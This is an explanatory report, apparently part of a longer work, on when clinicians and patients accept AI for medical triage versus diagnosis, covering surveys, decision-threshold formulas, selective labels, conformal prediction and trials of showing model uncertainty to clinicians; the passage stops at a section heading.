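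Baldus and colleagues suggest that people find triage frightening and do not understand it well, and that AI adds another thing they do not understand. Patients who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were indeed more likely to support it for triage, but knowledge no longer predicted support once the analysis adjusted for age, education and other factors. The question's format also matters, because a box left empty can mean either opposition or no opinion. Only 44.9% wanted to be told if AI decided the order in which patients were seen, compared with 80.8% for diagnostics. If most patients strongly objected to AI in triage, one would expect the reverse.

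*Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 Swedish patients who had been through AI triage and 14 doctors, nurses and other primary care staff. In the two regions studied, an automated chat asks patients about their symptoms and sends staff a report on how urgent the case is and what the diagnosis might be. One patient felt a need to exaggerate to get onto the priority list, fearing that the chat would otherwise recommend a website with sleep advice. Such distrust can make the triage less accurate.

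Both groups thought the chat suited simple complaints better, partly because patients find them easier to describe. One professional said it is easier to explain "the stomach hurting compared to the mind hurting", which suggests the chat may be less suited to a psychiatric clinic. The product is a triage tool, but it also suggests diagnoses, which is part of the work the Danish screeners wanted to keep for themselves. The staff worried that the report might lead to overdiagnosis and more prescriptions, and one said that patients could become convinced they had a condition and be difficult to talk out of it.

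### Clear cases or doubtful ones

The Danish screeners were most willing to hand over clear cases to AI, whereas many people elsewhere would use it mainly for doubtful ones. In the Aachen survey, 48.2% of patients wanted their doctor to consider the AI's result when unsure, 33.0% wanted the doctor always to consider it, and 18.8% wanted a diagnosis made without it.

Five of the 11 Dutch cardiologists would also use ARGUS only when they were uncertain, because they were short of time. One said that a patient who is obese, smokes and has diabetes is obviously at high risk, so entering all the data would waste effort. For a young patient at obviously low risk, the tool might only cause worry. Some of the experienced melanoma clinicians likewise turned to AI for a second opinion on the few spots they were unsure about.

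These preferences are compatible because sorting cases and advising on them are different jobs. The Danish screeners wanted to spend less time reading applications, and a model can save that time only on cases that nobody reads, so it makes sense for them to want it to sort the easy ones. A cardiologist examines the patient anyway, so an advisory tool adds little when the answer is obvious but may help with hard cases.

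The two groups also mean different things by being sure, since the Danish screeners considered the model's certainty and the German patients in Aachen considered the doctor's. Both conditions would be met if an unsure doctor consulted a model that was certain. But this would help only if the model is often right about the patients who puzzle doctors, which its average accuracy does not measure.

### Whether a clinician still looks

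People might be reacting to the name of the task, to how much harm a mistake could do, or to whether a clinician still looks at the case. A survey about mammograms comes closest to separating these. RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* (2025) reports on 518 patients who came for breast cancer screening at a Texas medical centre in 2023. Of these, 71% preferred AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, while fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone. Both uses are called screening, and both risk a missed cancer or a false alarm, so the main difference is whether a radiologist also reads the mammogram.

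Two national polls from the autumn of 2026 support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that American patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than clinicians assumed, and that human oversight was the reason. Only 36% of primary care clinicians believed that their patients were comfortable with such decisions. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) puts the gap at 20 percentage points, which implies that about 56% of patients were comfortable. The 36% figure reflects what clinicians believed about their patients, so it doesn't show what limits clinicians would set themselves.

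A few weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center had found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, as *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports. Much of the apparent conflict between the polls could come from their wording, since "relied on" suggests a doctor who does what the AI says, whereas oversight suggests one who checks it. The polls may also differ in other ways.

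Whether a task is called triage or diagnosis explains very little about whether people accept AI for it. Melanoma clinicians hesitated over AI that would filter out harmless spots, which is triage, while cardiologists could accept AI that helps to exclude a disease, which is part of diagnosis. The possible harm explains more. The Jordanian clinician was uncomfortable with AI choosing a drug, even though the prescription would still have needed the clinician's signature. In Aachen, too, support was lower for treatment decisions than for diagnostics. But harm alone cannot explain why people who accept AI as a radiologist's assistant refuse it as a replacement.

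The best single explanation for where people draw the line is whether a clinician still looks at the case. It also fits the Danish screeners, who would let a model send people to an interview but not turn them away. The main exception is that the Aachen patients were reluctant to let AI decide the order of the queue, even though all of them would still have seen a doctor. Patients seem to care about their place in the queue as well as who sees them.

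Clinicians can also be less involved than patients imagine. Many of the Swedish patients saw no need to question the chat's output, because they trusted the health service that used it. Yet some staff told Steerling and colleagues that they read the report mainly out of respect for the patient, and one patient met a doctor who asked all the same questions again. Another patient thought the greatest danger was feeling secure, because patients who assume the doctor has read their answers will not repeat them, and the doctor may then decide without knowing them.

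## Why can one prediction be enough to refer a patient but not to diagnose?

Doctors often act without being certain what is wrong, and how sure they need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extremes. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor who sees a suspicious lung lesion wants to be almost 100% sure it is cancer before starting treatment. For the same reason, a screener may reasonably interview a patient because of a 70% prediction but not base a diagnosis on it.

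### The threshold rule

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer turned this idea into a formula in 1975. They had treatment in mind, but *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends it to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the formula from the value (U) of four outcomes: the clinician acts or waits, and the patient has the condition or does not. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, then on average:

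value of acting = p × U(act, condition) + (1 − p) × U(act, no condition)

value of waiting = p × U(wait, condition) + (1 − p) × U(wait, no condition)

Let B be the benefit of acting rightly, meaning how much better off a patient with the condition is if the clinician acts. Let C be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off a patient without the condition is if the clinician acts. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

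expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Acting is worthwhile when this gain is positive, which is the case when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose John, the fictional patient with panic attacks, has a 70% chance of panic disorder. The benefits and harms in this table are invented.

| Decision | B | C | Threshold | Expected gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview John instead of turning him away | 9 | 1 | 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.10 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.0 |
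| Diagnose panic disorder and start treatment without an interview | 1 | 4 | 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.80 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 |

An interview would help John a lot because he would otherwise get no treatment from the clinic, and a mistake would waste only about an hour. Diagnosing him immediately would help much less, because an interview would probably lead to the same treatment a few weeks later. A mistake would also do more harm, because he might spend 12 weeks on a programme for the wrong disorder. The 70% prediction is therefore well above the threshold for an interview but below the threshold for a diagnosis.

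Only the ratio of C to B matters. At 70%, the odds of being right are 7 to 3, so acting is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct decision. If patients could leave the wrong programme after a week, C might fall from 4 to 2, and 70% would be enough for the diagnosis as well. Under this rule, diagnosis therefore doesn't always require more certainty than triage, as the malaria example also shows.

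The patient's priorities also affect the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. If John minded the wrong programme twice as much as the table assumes, C would be 8 and the threshold 0.89. They note that clinicians have not used this threshold model widely, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply in practice. It is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for setting exact cut-offs.

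In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The Danish clinic's interview is such a test, and John, at 70%, falls between the thresholds of 10% and 80%. A low threshold for interviews would also help explain why so many of them do not lead to treatment, which is not in itself a sign of bad screening.

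### Two decisions, two probabilities

However, the 70% has to be the probability of the right event. The decision to interview John depends on the probability that he has anything the clinic treats, while the diagnosis depends on the probability that he has panic disorder in particular. If he really has a 70% chance of panic disorder, his chance of having something the clinic treats is at least as high. But the Danish model's percentages assume that the clinic will treat the applicant for one of four disorders, so they can't show whether it should.

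Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found that the same problem affects other systems that rank possible answers. They asked how well the gap between the first and second candidates indicates that the first is correct. The gap helped with Exomiser, which ranks genes that might explain a patient's symptoms. Exomiser's top answer was right in 13.3% of cases of very rare disease, rising to 29.0% among the tenth of cases with the largest gap.

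They also tested a system that searches for research abstracts relevant to a scientific claim. They hid some of the relevant abstracts so that some searches had no right answer. Of three signals for detecting those searches, the gap was the worst, because comparing candidates mathematically cancels out whatever they have in common, including a poor fit. A clinic that wants to use a model for both decisions may therefore need two outputs, one for whether the applicant is suitable and one for which disorder is most likely.

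### When a model should hand over a case

The threshold rule compares interviewing an applicant with turning them away. The Danish psychologist who wanted "clear yeses" to go straight to an interview was instead proposing to skip the screener's reading of the form. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a machine should decide a case and when it should defer it. Engineers call deferring a case "rejecting" it, but this doesn't mean turning a patient away.

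Let p be the probability of the model's top answer, E the cost of an error and R the cost of having a human review the case. If the model decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. It should decide only if this is no more than R, which means:

p ≥ 1 − R / E

Suppose a screener takes 10 minutes to read an application, and wrongly forwarding someone wastes a 60-minute interview. The model should then forward an applicant without a screener reading the application only if the probability that the applicant is suitable is at least 1 − 10/60, or 83%. At 70%, automatic forwarding would waste 18 minutes on average, so it is better for a screener to read the application. At 90%, it would waste only 6 minutes, so the screener can skip the application. One of the Danish psychologists suggested that 70% was sufficient, which would be right if reading an application took 18 minutes.

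Rejecting an applicant requires much more certainty than forwarding one. In the table, missing someone who needs treatment is nine times as bad as a wasted interview, so it counts as 540 minutes. The model should therefore reject an applicant on its own only if its predicted probability that they are unsuitable is at least 1 − 10/540, or about 98%. A model that applies the same rule to both decisions can forward many people and reject almost nobody.

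These calculations assume that the screener is always right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) instead lets the reviewer's reliability change over time, as it might over a long day. If review takes no time and all errors are equally bad, the model should defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. But suppose a review takes 10 minutes and one in ten ends in an error that loses as much time as a wasted interview. Each review would then use an average of 16 minutes, counting the time lost to errors. The threshold for forwarding would fall from 83% to 73%, which is a reason to let the model decide more cases when the screener is less reliable.

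The probabilities also have to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and reviews if the model's probabilities are wrong. If only 75% of the applicants with a predicted 90% chance of being suitable were actually suitable, forwarding them would waste an average of 15 minutes per applicant, and a screener should have read their forms.

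### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

Wrongly rejecting an applicant does more harm than wrongly forwarding one, and the mistake is harder to discover. When a clinic forwards applicants, it learns from their interviews how many were suitable, so it can check and correct the model's probabilities. But it usually never finds out which of the people it turned away needed treatment. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists health care among the other fields where decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept.

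Chow's rule permits a model to reject a patient at 98% confidence, but the clinic could not tell from its ordinary records whether the 98% was correct. Retraining the model on accepted patients would not solve the problem, because they may differ from those it rejected. This inability to check the model's confidence is a better argument for never letting a model reject anyone than the harm from wrong rejections alone.

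The clinic could interview a random sample of the people the model would reject, but the sample would need to be large. If 2% of those people were suitable, the clinic would find an average of one suitable person in 50 interviews, and a sample that small could not distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 5%. A better model would require an even larger sample because its errors would be rarer.

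### The reasons clinicians give

Clinicians seldom mention thresholds when they explain the limits they place on a model. They more often mention a later human check, information the model lacks, accountability and their professional role.

Five of the 11 cardiologists and nine of the 20 patients whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed said a person should interpret or check the result of ARGUS, the tool for excluding heart disease, and be able to overrule it. A later check is a good reason to treat triage and diagnosis differently, because it limits the harm from a mistake. The interviewer can notice within an hour that the model wrongly forwarded John, while his therapist may notice a wrong diagnosis only after weeks of treatment. This reason would weaken as models improved, because the check would catch fewer mistakes and might eventually not be worth the effort.

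The lack of free text could be fixed sooner. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, which summarises 31 earlier reviews, found that AI for screening relied mostly on analysing language, including clinical notes and speech. According to Kelly and colleagues, the Danish model doesn't use applicants' own words because the clinic's dataset did not include them. But this gap can't explain why the psychologists accepted the model for triage and not for diagnosis. Screeners also depend on free text when they sort applications, so its absence is a reason to distrust the model for both tasks.

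Diagnosis differs from referral because it depends on information from the interview, such as John's answers to follow-up questions and which of his problems he most wants help with. Even a model that read every word of his application would lack this information. It could get it from a transcript or by questioning John itself, so this reason for not relying on a model to diagnose might also weaken, but someone or something would still have to interview him.

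Questions about accountability would remain even if models became more accurate. In the studies that Hudson and colleagues reviewed, mental health clinicians asked whether patients, clinicians, health care organisations or developers would be responsible for harm, and this uncertainty was central to their reluctance. Some of the Dutch cardiologists felt uneasy about taking full responsibility for a system that is neither fully transparent nor perfectly accurate. One argued that clinicians would no longer be responsible if strict rules dictated what to do at each score.

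Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that blame stays with the human. They combined an experiment on ultrasound scans with an earlier one on academic advice, for a total of 323 participants. People gave an expert lower ratings after a mistake, even when AI corrected it, while their trust in the AI changed comparatively little. But the mistakes were the expert's own, so the experiments don't show whom patients would blame if a clinician followed a wrong prediction.

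Accountability also applies to triage. Most of the Turkish emergency specialists surveyed for *Perceptions and concerns of emergency medicine practitioners about artificial intelligence* expected AI triage to be useful in a pandemic, but they thought both the AI and the clinician should be accountable for any problems it caused. Accountability is therefore a reason for caution with both tasks. It supports a stricter limit on diagnosis only where a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a triage error or the law treats the two tasks differently.

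The last reason is the clinician's role. Mental health clinicians in the studies Hudson and colleagues reviewed generally expected AI to change their paperwork more than their assessments or their relationships with patients. Some worried that employers would promote it as a cheaper substitute for clinical care. These worries have some basis, because five of the 11 Dutch cardiologists thought ARGUS might let other staff, such as general practitioners, take over part of their work. One didn't see why using the tool required an expensive cardiologist.

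Better models would probably make these worries stronger. But professional role is a weaker argument for the limit than the others, because clinicians' interest in keeping a task does not show that patients are safer when they keep it. Ten of the 11 cardiologists also said their role includes discussing the findings, comforting patients and not following the algorithm blindly. This is a good reason for a clinician to explain and discuss a diagnosis, but a model could still suggest the diagnosis.

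### Is triage a diagnosis under another name?

Sorting patients requires some idea of what is wrong with them. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* notes that triage can be seen as a diagnostic test for how urgent a case really is, with a sensitivity and specificity. A critic could argue that clinicians who accept a model's triage already rely on its diagnostic judgement, and so have no good reason to refuse its diagnosis.

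The reply is that triage uses the probabilities of several diagnoses without committing to one. Safari, Mohamed and He (2026), in *Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency*, propose that emergency doctors rank the possible diagnoses in this way:

priority = probability of the disease × its urgency if present

Urgency is higher if missing the disease would do severe or permanent harm, if treatment helps a lot, and if the time for treatment is short. A severe headache may come from harmless tension or from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that kills about 35% of patients. Suppose the bleed has a probability of 2% and an urgency of 100, while tension has a probability of 90% and an urgency of 1. Multiplying probability by urgency gives the bleed a priority of 2 and tension a priority of 0.9, so the doctor should investigate the bleed first. But a doctor who diagnosed a bleed at this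 point would be wrong 98% of the time. Safari and colleagues say their rule still needs development and testing, but the example doesn't depend on the exact scores.

The critic is right that triage needs good diagnostic information. A model that gave the bleed a probability of 0.1% would rank it below tension headache and might send the patient to the back of the queue. A triage tool therefore still needs to be tested on how well it recognises disease.

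Ruling someone out is harder to defend as mere sorting. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a doctor's three usual options: exclude the diagnosis, investigate further, or treat. Excluding a disease means diagnosing its absence, which ends the investigation as a positive diagnosis does. If a model turned John away, the clinic would be concluding that he has nothing it can treat.

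This is a serious objection to letting a model do all triage but no diagnosis. The Danish screeners avoid it because they also refused to let the model reject people. But it does mean that the distinction between triage and diagnosis doesn't quite match what a model should be allowed to do. A better distinction is between decisions that someone will reconsider and decisions that end the search. For example, a low-risk ARGUS result would end the search if it automatically cancelled the scan.

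### The price of moving people forward

A model that can forward people but never reject them can still do harm by forwarding too many, which emergency departments call overtriage. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* explains that giving minor cases too much priority causes crowding and wastes resources, while undertriage delays care for serious cases and can lead to deaths. In the Danish case, the equivalent of overtriage is interviewing someone the clinic can't help.

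The threshold rule already includes this harm as C, and interviewing John would still be justified if C were much larger. If the benefit of a justified interview is 9, a 70% chance that he is suitable is high enough unless the harm of a wasted interview exceeds 21. But C is an average, and the harm is much greater in some cases. Without a separate check for suicide risk, automatic forwarding could leave an applicant who needs a prompt telephone call waiting weeks for an interview.

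Scarcity is a harder problem because a model that rejects nobody can still help determine who misses out. Suppose that 100 people apply for 40 interviews and the model forwards 30 of them automatically. The other 70 must compete for the remaining 10 places, so their average chance is 14%.

Sixty people would miss out even without the model, and they lose nothing by its use if a screener would have chosen the same 30. But a model forwards the applicants whose predictions are most certain, and they may not be the ones who most need help. In the profiles Kelly and colleagues wrote, Mark's fear of bridges affects his daily life only mildly, while Jane feels hopeless and is struggling at work. The prediction for Mark could easily be more certain, because his problem is plainer, and he could get a place that Jane needs more.

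When places are limited, the clinic can no longer rely only on comparing each applicant with a threshold of 0.10, because interviewing one person means not interviewing another. It has to compare how much applicants stand to gain, which depends on how ill they are as well as how likely they are to be suitable.

In practice the Danish clinic interviews most applicants, so scarcity mainly means a longer wait. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates this effect in a radiology department with one radiologist. An AI tool moved brain scans that seemed to show a blocked artery to the front of the queue. Patients with a blockage waited less, but patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a kind of bleed the tool did not check for, waited longer.

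In a moderately busy department, the best setting delayed patients with bleeds by less than 15 minutes on average. When the tool flagged many more scans by mistake, the delay rose to about 50 minutes and patients with blockages gained less time. At the tool's usual accuracy, patients with blockages always gained more time than patients with bleeds lost, so using the tool can be worthwhile, but a clinic has to measure both the gain and the loss. A psychiatric clinic could limit the harm by using the model to reduce screeners' reading but not to reserve places. The applicants it forwards would join the same queue as everyone else, and a psychologist would decide whom to see first.

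## Does showing a model's certainty help clinicians rely on it correctly?

The Danish screeners said they would trust a model more when it was certain. A clinic could show how certain the model is of each prediction, so that screeners check the uncertain ones closely and spend less time on the rest. In experiments, some such displays have raised clinicians' trust or made them more careful when the model was uncertain. The evidence that these displays improve decisions is much weaker, partly because a model can be certain and still be wrong.

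### Repeating the prediction

PrISM, the Danish model, is a small neural network, made up of units that each combine several numbers into one and pass on the result. Many developers switch off random units while training a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them. This technique, called dropout, normally ends with training, but Kelly and colleagues kept using it afterwards. PrISM repeats its calculation 100 times for each applicant, switching off about 5% of the units at random each time, which is why the results in the violin plots spread out.

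Suppose the model is run 100 times for each of two applicants, Anna and Peter, and gives both an average probability of 70% for panic treatment. Anna's results range from 66% to 74%, and Peter's from 35% to 95%. In some of Peter's runs, another treatment may have scored higher. The remaining uncertainty about Anna probably comes from the data, because people who give answers like hers end up in different treatments. Peter's wide range suggests that the model's predictions for him are unreliable, perhaps because its training data included few people like him.

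One of the Danish psychologists thought 70% might be enough if there was little uncertainty, which would mean accepting the prediction for Anna but not for Peter. But the expected gain from an interview depends only on the average probability, so if 70% is accurate for both, an interview is equally worthwhile for both. The spread of results helps show how far to rely on the 70%. In the invented example of John, diagnosing a patient without an interview required a probability of 80%. Anna's results are all below that, while Peter's fall on both sides, so a better estimate could change the decision about him.

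The spread also depends on the designers' choices, since switching off more units usually widens it. A spread that counts as narrow for one model may therefore be wide for another.

### Checking the percentages

A narrow spread means only that the 100 results are close together. To find out whether 70% is accurate, a clinic has to compare the model's probabilities with what happened to many patients. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not.

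Suppose a model gives ten applicants an 80% chance of needing panic treatment, and eight of them do need it:

Brier score = (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

If only five of them need it, the model was overconfident and the score is worse:

Brier score = (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34

In the second case, a model that gave everyone 50% would score 0.25. It would be perfectly calibrated, because half of the applicants needed the treatment, but useless for telling them apart. A model that gave 90% to the five who needed panic treatment and 10% to the other five would score 0.01. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to distinguish between patients, so a clinic that wants to know whether 80% of the patients given an 80% probability need the treatment has to check calibration separately.

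Calibration is also little help with unfamiliar cases. *PolypSAM-Open* illustrates this with software that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) during a colonoscopy. A standard version of the model rated surgical instruments as more familiar than real polyps and drew neat outlines around the instruments, with no sign of a problem. Repeating a prediction may not reveal such a mistake, because every run uses the same network, trained on the same records. If the network has learned a misleading pattern, all 100 runs can agree on the wrong answer.

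### A list instead of a percentage

Once the Danish screeners trusted the model, they wanted to spend less time interacting with it, and inspecting violin plots takes time. Kelly and colleagues therefore suggest a traffic light, which they have not yet tested. It would use conformal prediction, a method that produces a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. If the clinic wanted the list to include the right treatment for 90% of patients, the simplest version would work like this:

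1. Take 99 past patients whose right treatment is known and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. Give each of them an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right treatment. If the right treatment had a probability of 90%, the error score is 0.10.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.60.
4. For a new applicant, calculate the error score each treatment would have if it were the right one, and list every treatment that scores 0.60 or less. Here, that means every treatment with a probability of at least 40%.

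The method works because the new applicant's error score for the right treatment is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, if the applicant comes from the same population as the 99. The right treatment is on the list in 90 of those places, because the score is no higher than the cut-off.

The proposed traffic light is green when the list has one treatment, amber when it has several, and red when it has none. John's probabilities come from the earlier example, and the other two applicants are invented.

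| Applicant | Panic | Depression | Social phobia | Specific phobia | List | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% | Panic | Green |
| Maria | 45% | 42% | 9% | 4% | Panic, depression | Amber |
| Erik | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | Empty | Red |

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients and doesn't apply to each list separately. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a list containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two, which is more than the guarantee supports. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants get a green light and 30 get amber. If all 30 amber lists include the right treatment but only 60 of the green ones do, the method has met its 90% guarantee, but a green light is wrong for one in seven of the applicants who get it.

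The guarantee also averages over the possible groups of past patients, so a clinic with an unusual group can get worse results. With 99 patients, there is less than a 1% chance that the lists will include the right treatment for under 80% of future patients. With nine patients, where the cut-off would be the highest of the nine scores, that chance is about 13%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on groups that are too small because the usual guarantee holds for a group of any size.

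For the Danish clinic, a more serious problem is that a green light would not mean an applicant is suitable. Someone with none of the four disorders could have the same probabilities as John and would also get a green light. The guarantee would not cover such an applicant if the clinic had treated all 99 past patients. The red light might not help either. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least 25%, and the red light would never come on with a cut-off of 0.75 or more.

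A case can get an amber light even if a human would find it clear. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, which applies the method to eye diseases, explains that easy cases can have a single label while ambiguous ones have more. But in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the model's lists of labels exactly matched those experts had given to images of cervical cells only about a third of the time. A screener who treated every green case as clear could therefore skip some that a colleague would want to discuss.

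It is also unclear how a clinician should use a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to decide with one is "underdefined". Maria's list, for example, doesn't show that panic disorder is slightly more likely than depression. To weigh the benefit of acting against the harm of a mistake, a screener needs a probability, which the traffic light would not show.

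### What happened when clinicians saw the model's certainty

A display of certainty should lead to appropriate reliance and not just to more trust, which could rise equally for right and wrong predictions.

Some of the early evidence came from outside medicine. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied people who predicted incomes with the help of a model. Confidence scores helped them judge how much to trust the model, but explanations of its predictions made no significant difference, according to *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025).

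Rezaeian and colleagues then tested confidence scores on 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone, then with a model's suggestions, and then with its probabilities as well. The model was right 81% of the time. Compared with when they saw no probabilities, the clinicians rated their trust 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale when the model's confidence was below 90%, and 0.10 points higher when it was 90% or above. The increase could easily be due to chance, although the researchers call it substantial in their abstract.

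The clinicians also took longer over images when the model's confidence was low. This may be sensible caution, but images that are difficult for the model are probably difficult for people too, so the clinicians might have taken longer even without seeing the model's confidence.

Rezaeian and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the displayed confidence was high, which they count as statistically significant and attribute to overreliance. Accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the displayed confidence was low, which they do not count as significant. It is odd for a single analysis of the same clinicians to find the smaller difference significant but not the larger one. All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected their accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence that high confidence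 misleads clinicians, and it offers no evidence that showing confidence helps them.

Trust rose more clearly in an experiment with MRI scans of spinal tuberculosis. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline the diseased area and used dropout sampling to map where the outline was uncertain. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, half with only the outline and half with the uncertainty map as well.

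| Average result | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The map did contain useful information. In the third of test cases with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1% of the pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. Duan and colleagues also chose an uncertainty threshold above which a physician should check the outline. 84% of the unreliable outlines were above the threshold, but about one in ten of the outlines below it were also unreliable.

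But the experiment doesn't show that the physicians used this information well. Five of the 30 cases were obvious failures, and the map highlighted the mistake in four of them. Duan and colleagues do not report whether trust fell in those five cases, or whether the physicians found the mistakes. The map did not improve the outlines, so the higher quality ratings may mean that it made the physicians more generous. The shorter reviews could mean that they looked in the right places or that they checked less.

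### Fewer mistakes, or different ones?

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 American pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference picture. The trial compared their decisions with the right answers. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Fifteen of them saw only ticks and crosses for features such as colour and shape. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 predictions made with dropout sampling. The histogram was a solid green bar when the model was certain and a spread of colours when it was not.

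The researchers included far more AI mistakes than the model would normally make. Each group made 1,500 decisions with AI advice:

| AI advice | Decisions per group | Right decisions, advice only | Right decisions, advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a correctly filled bottle | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrongly filled bottle | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correctly filled bottle | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
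| Approve a wrongly filled bottle | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Overall, the pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without AI, 94.2% with advice only and 93.1% with advice and the histogram. The histogram group did better in three of the four situations but worse in the most common one. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve the wrong drug, but they base this on 25 right decisions out of 30 in one group and 23 in the other.

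The histogram group caught about 16 more wrongly filled bottles than the other group, but also rejected about 34 more correctly filled ones. That trade is worthwhile if missing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary second check, which it probably is. However, 24% of the bottles in the trial were wrongly filled, while Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% in American community pharmacies. If the pharmacists performed the same way there, they would make about 44 more unnecessary rejections for each additional wrong bottle they caught. The groups were also small and consisted of different people, so the histogram may not explain all of the difference between them.

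*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analysed trust in the same trial. At the end, pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted the AI more than those who did not. Their average trust over the whole session was also higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 70, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Trust fell after the AI approved a wrong drug, and it fell further in the histogram group. The pharmacists rated their trust only after learning the right answer, so the fall doesn't show that the histogram had warned them. The histograms for these mistakes showed high certainty, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this made the pharmacists lose more trust.

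The histogram group also lost trust when the AI correctly rejected a bottle. In 16 of these 22 cases, the histogram showed a wide spread of colours, which the pharmacists seem to have taken as a sign that the AI was not very good. If clinicians react this way in practice, they may lose trust in a developer who reports uncertainty honestly, in the cases where the display is most useful.

Some pharmacists treated the colours as a signal to slow down. One said that "just knowing there's uncertainty, is enough". People who used a language model in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also tended to treat displayed uncertainty as a cue to check the answer rather than as an exact measure of reliability. Using it as a cue can be sensible, but it doesn't help when the model is certain and wrong. Another pharmacist found it easier to decide when the bar was all green, but the bar was also all green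 when the AI approved the wrong drug.

It is unclear whether the histogram saved pharmacists any effort. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists who had it decided faster in all four situations. But Tsai, Kim and colleagues tracked the same pharmacists' eyes and found that those with the histogram spent longer looking at the pill images (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, 2025). Both results could be true if the pharmacists with the histogram spent less time looking elsewhere.

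The pharmacists' trial is the best test of decisions among these experiments. Its display changed the kinds of mistakes people made more than the number. A clinic might still want this change if it prevents the more dangerous mistakes. However, checking pills against a picture is much simpler than screening an application, and a screener rarely learns the right answer immediately.

Clinicians' own confidence is no better than trust as a sign of good decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the change may have come from rereading alone. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' confidence did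 not vary with whether the AI was right. Asking staff whether a display makes them feel surer is therefore a poor way for a clinic to learn whether it helps patients.

### What clinicians want to know

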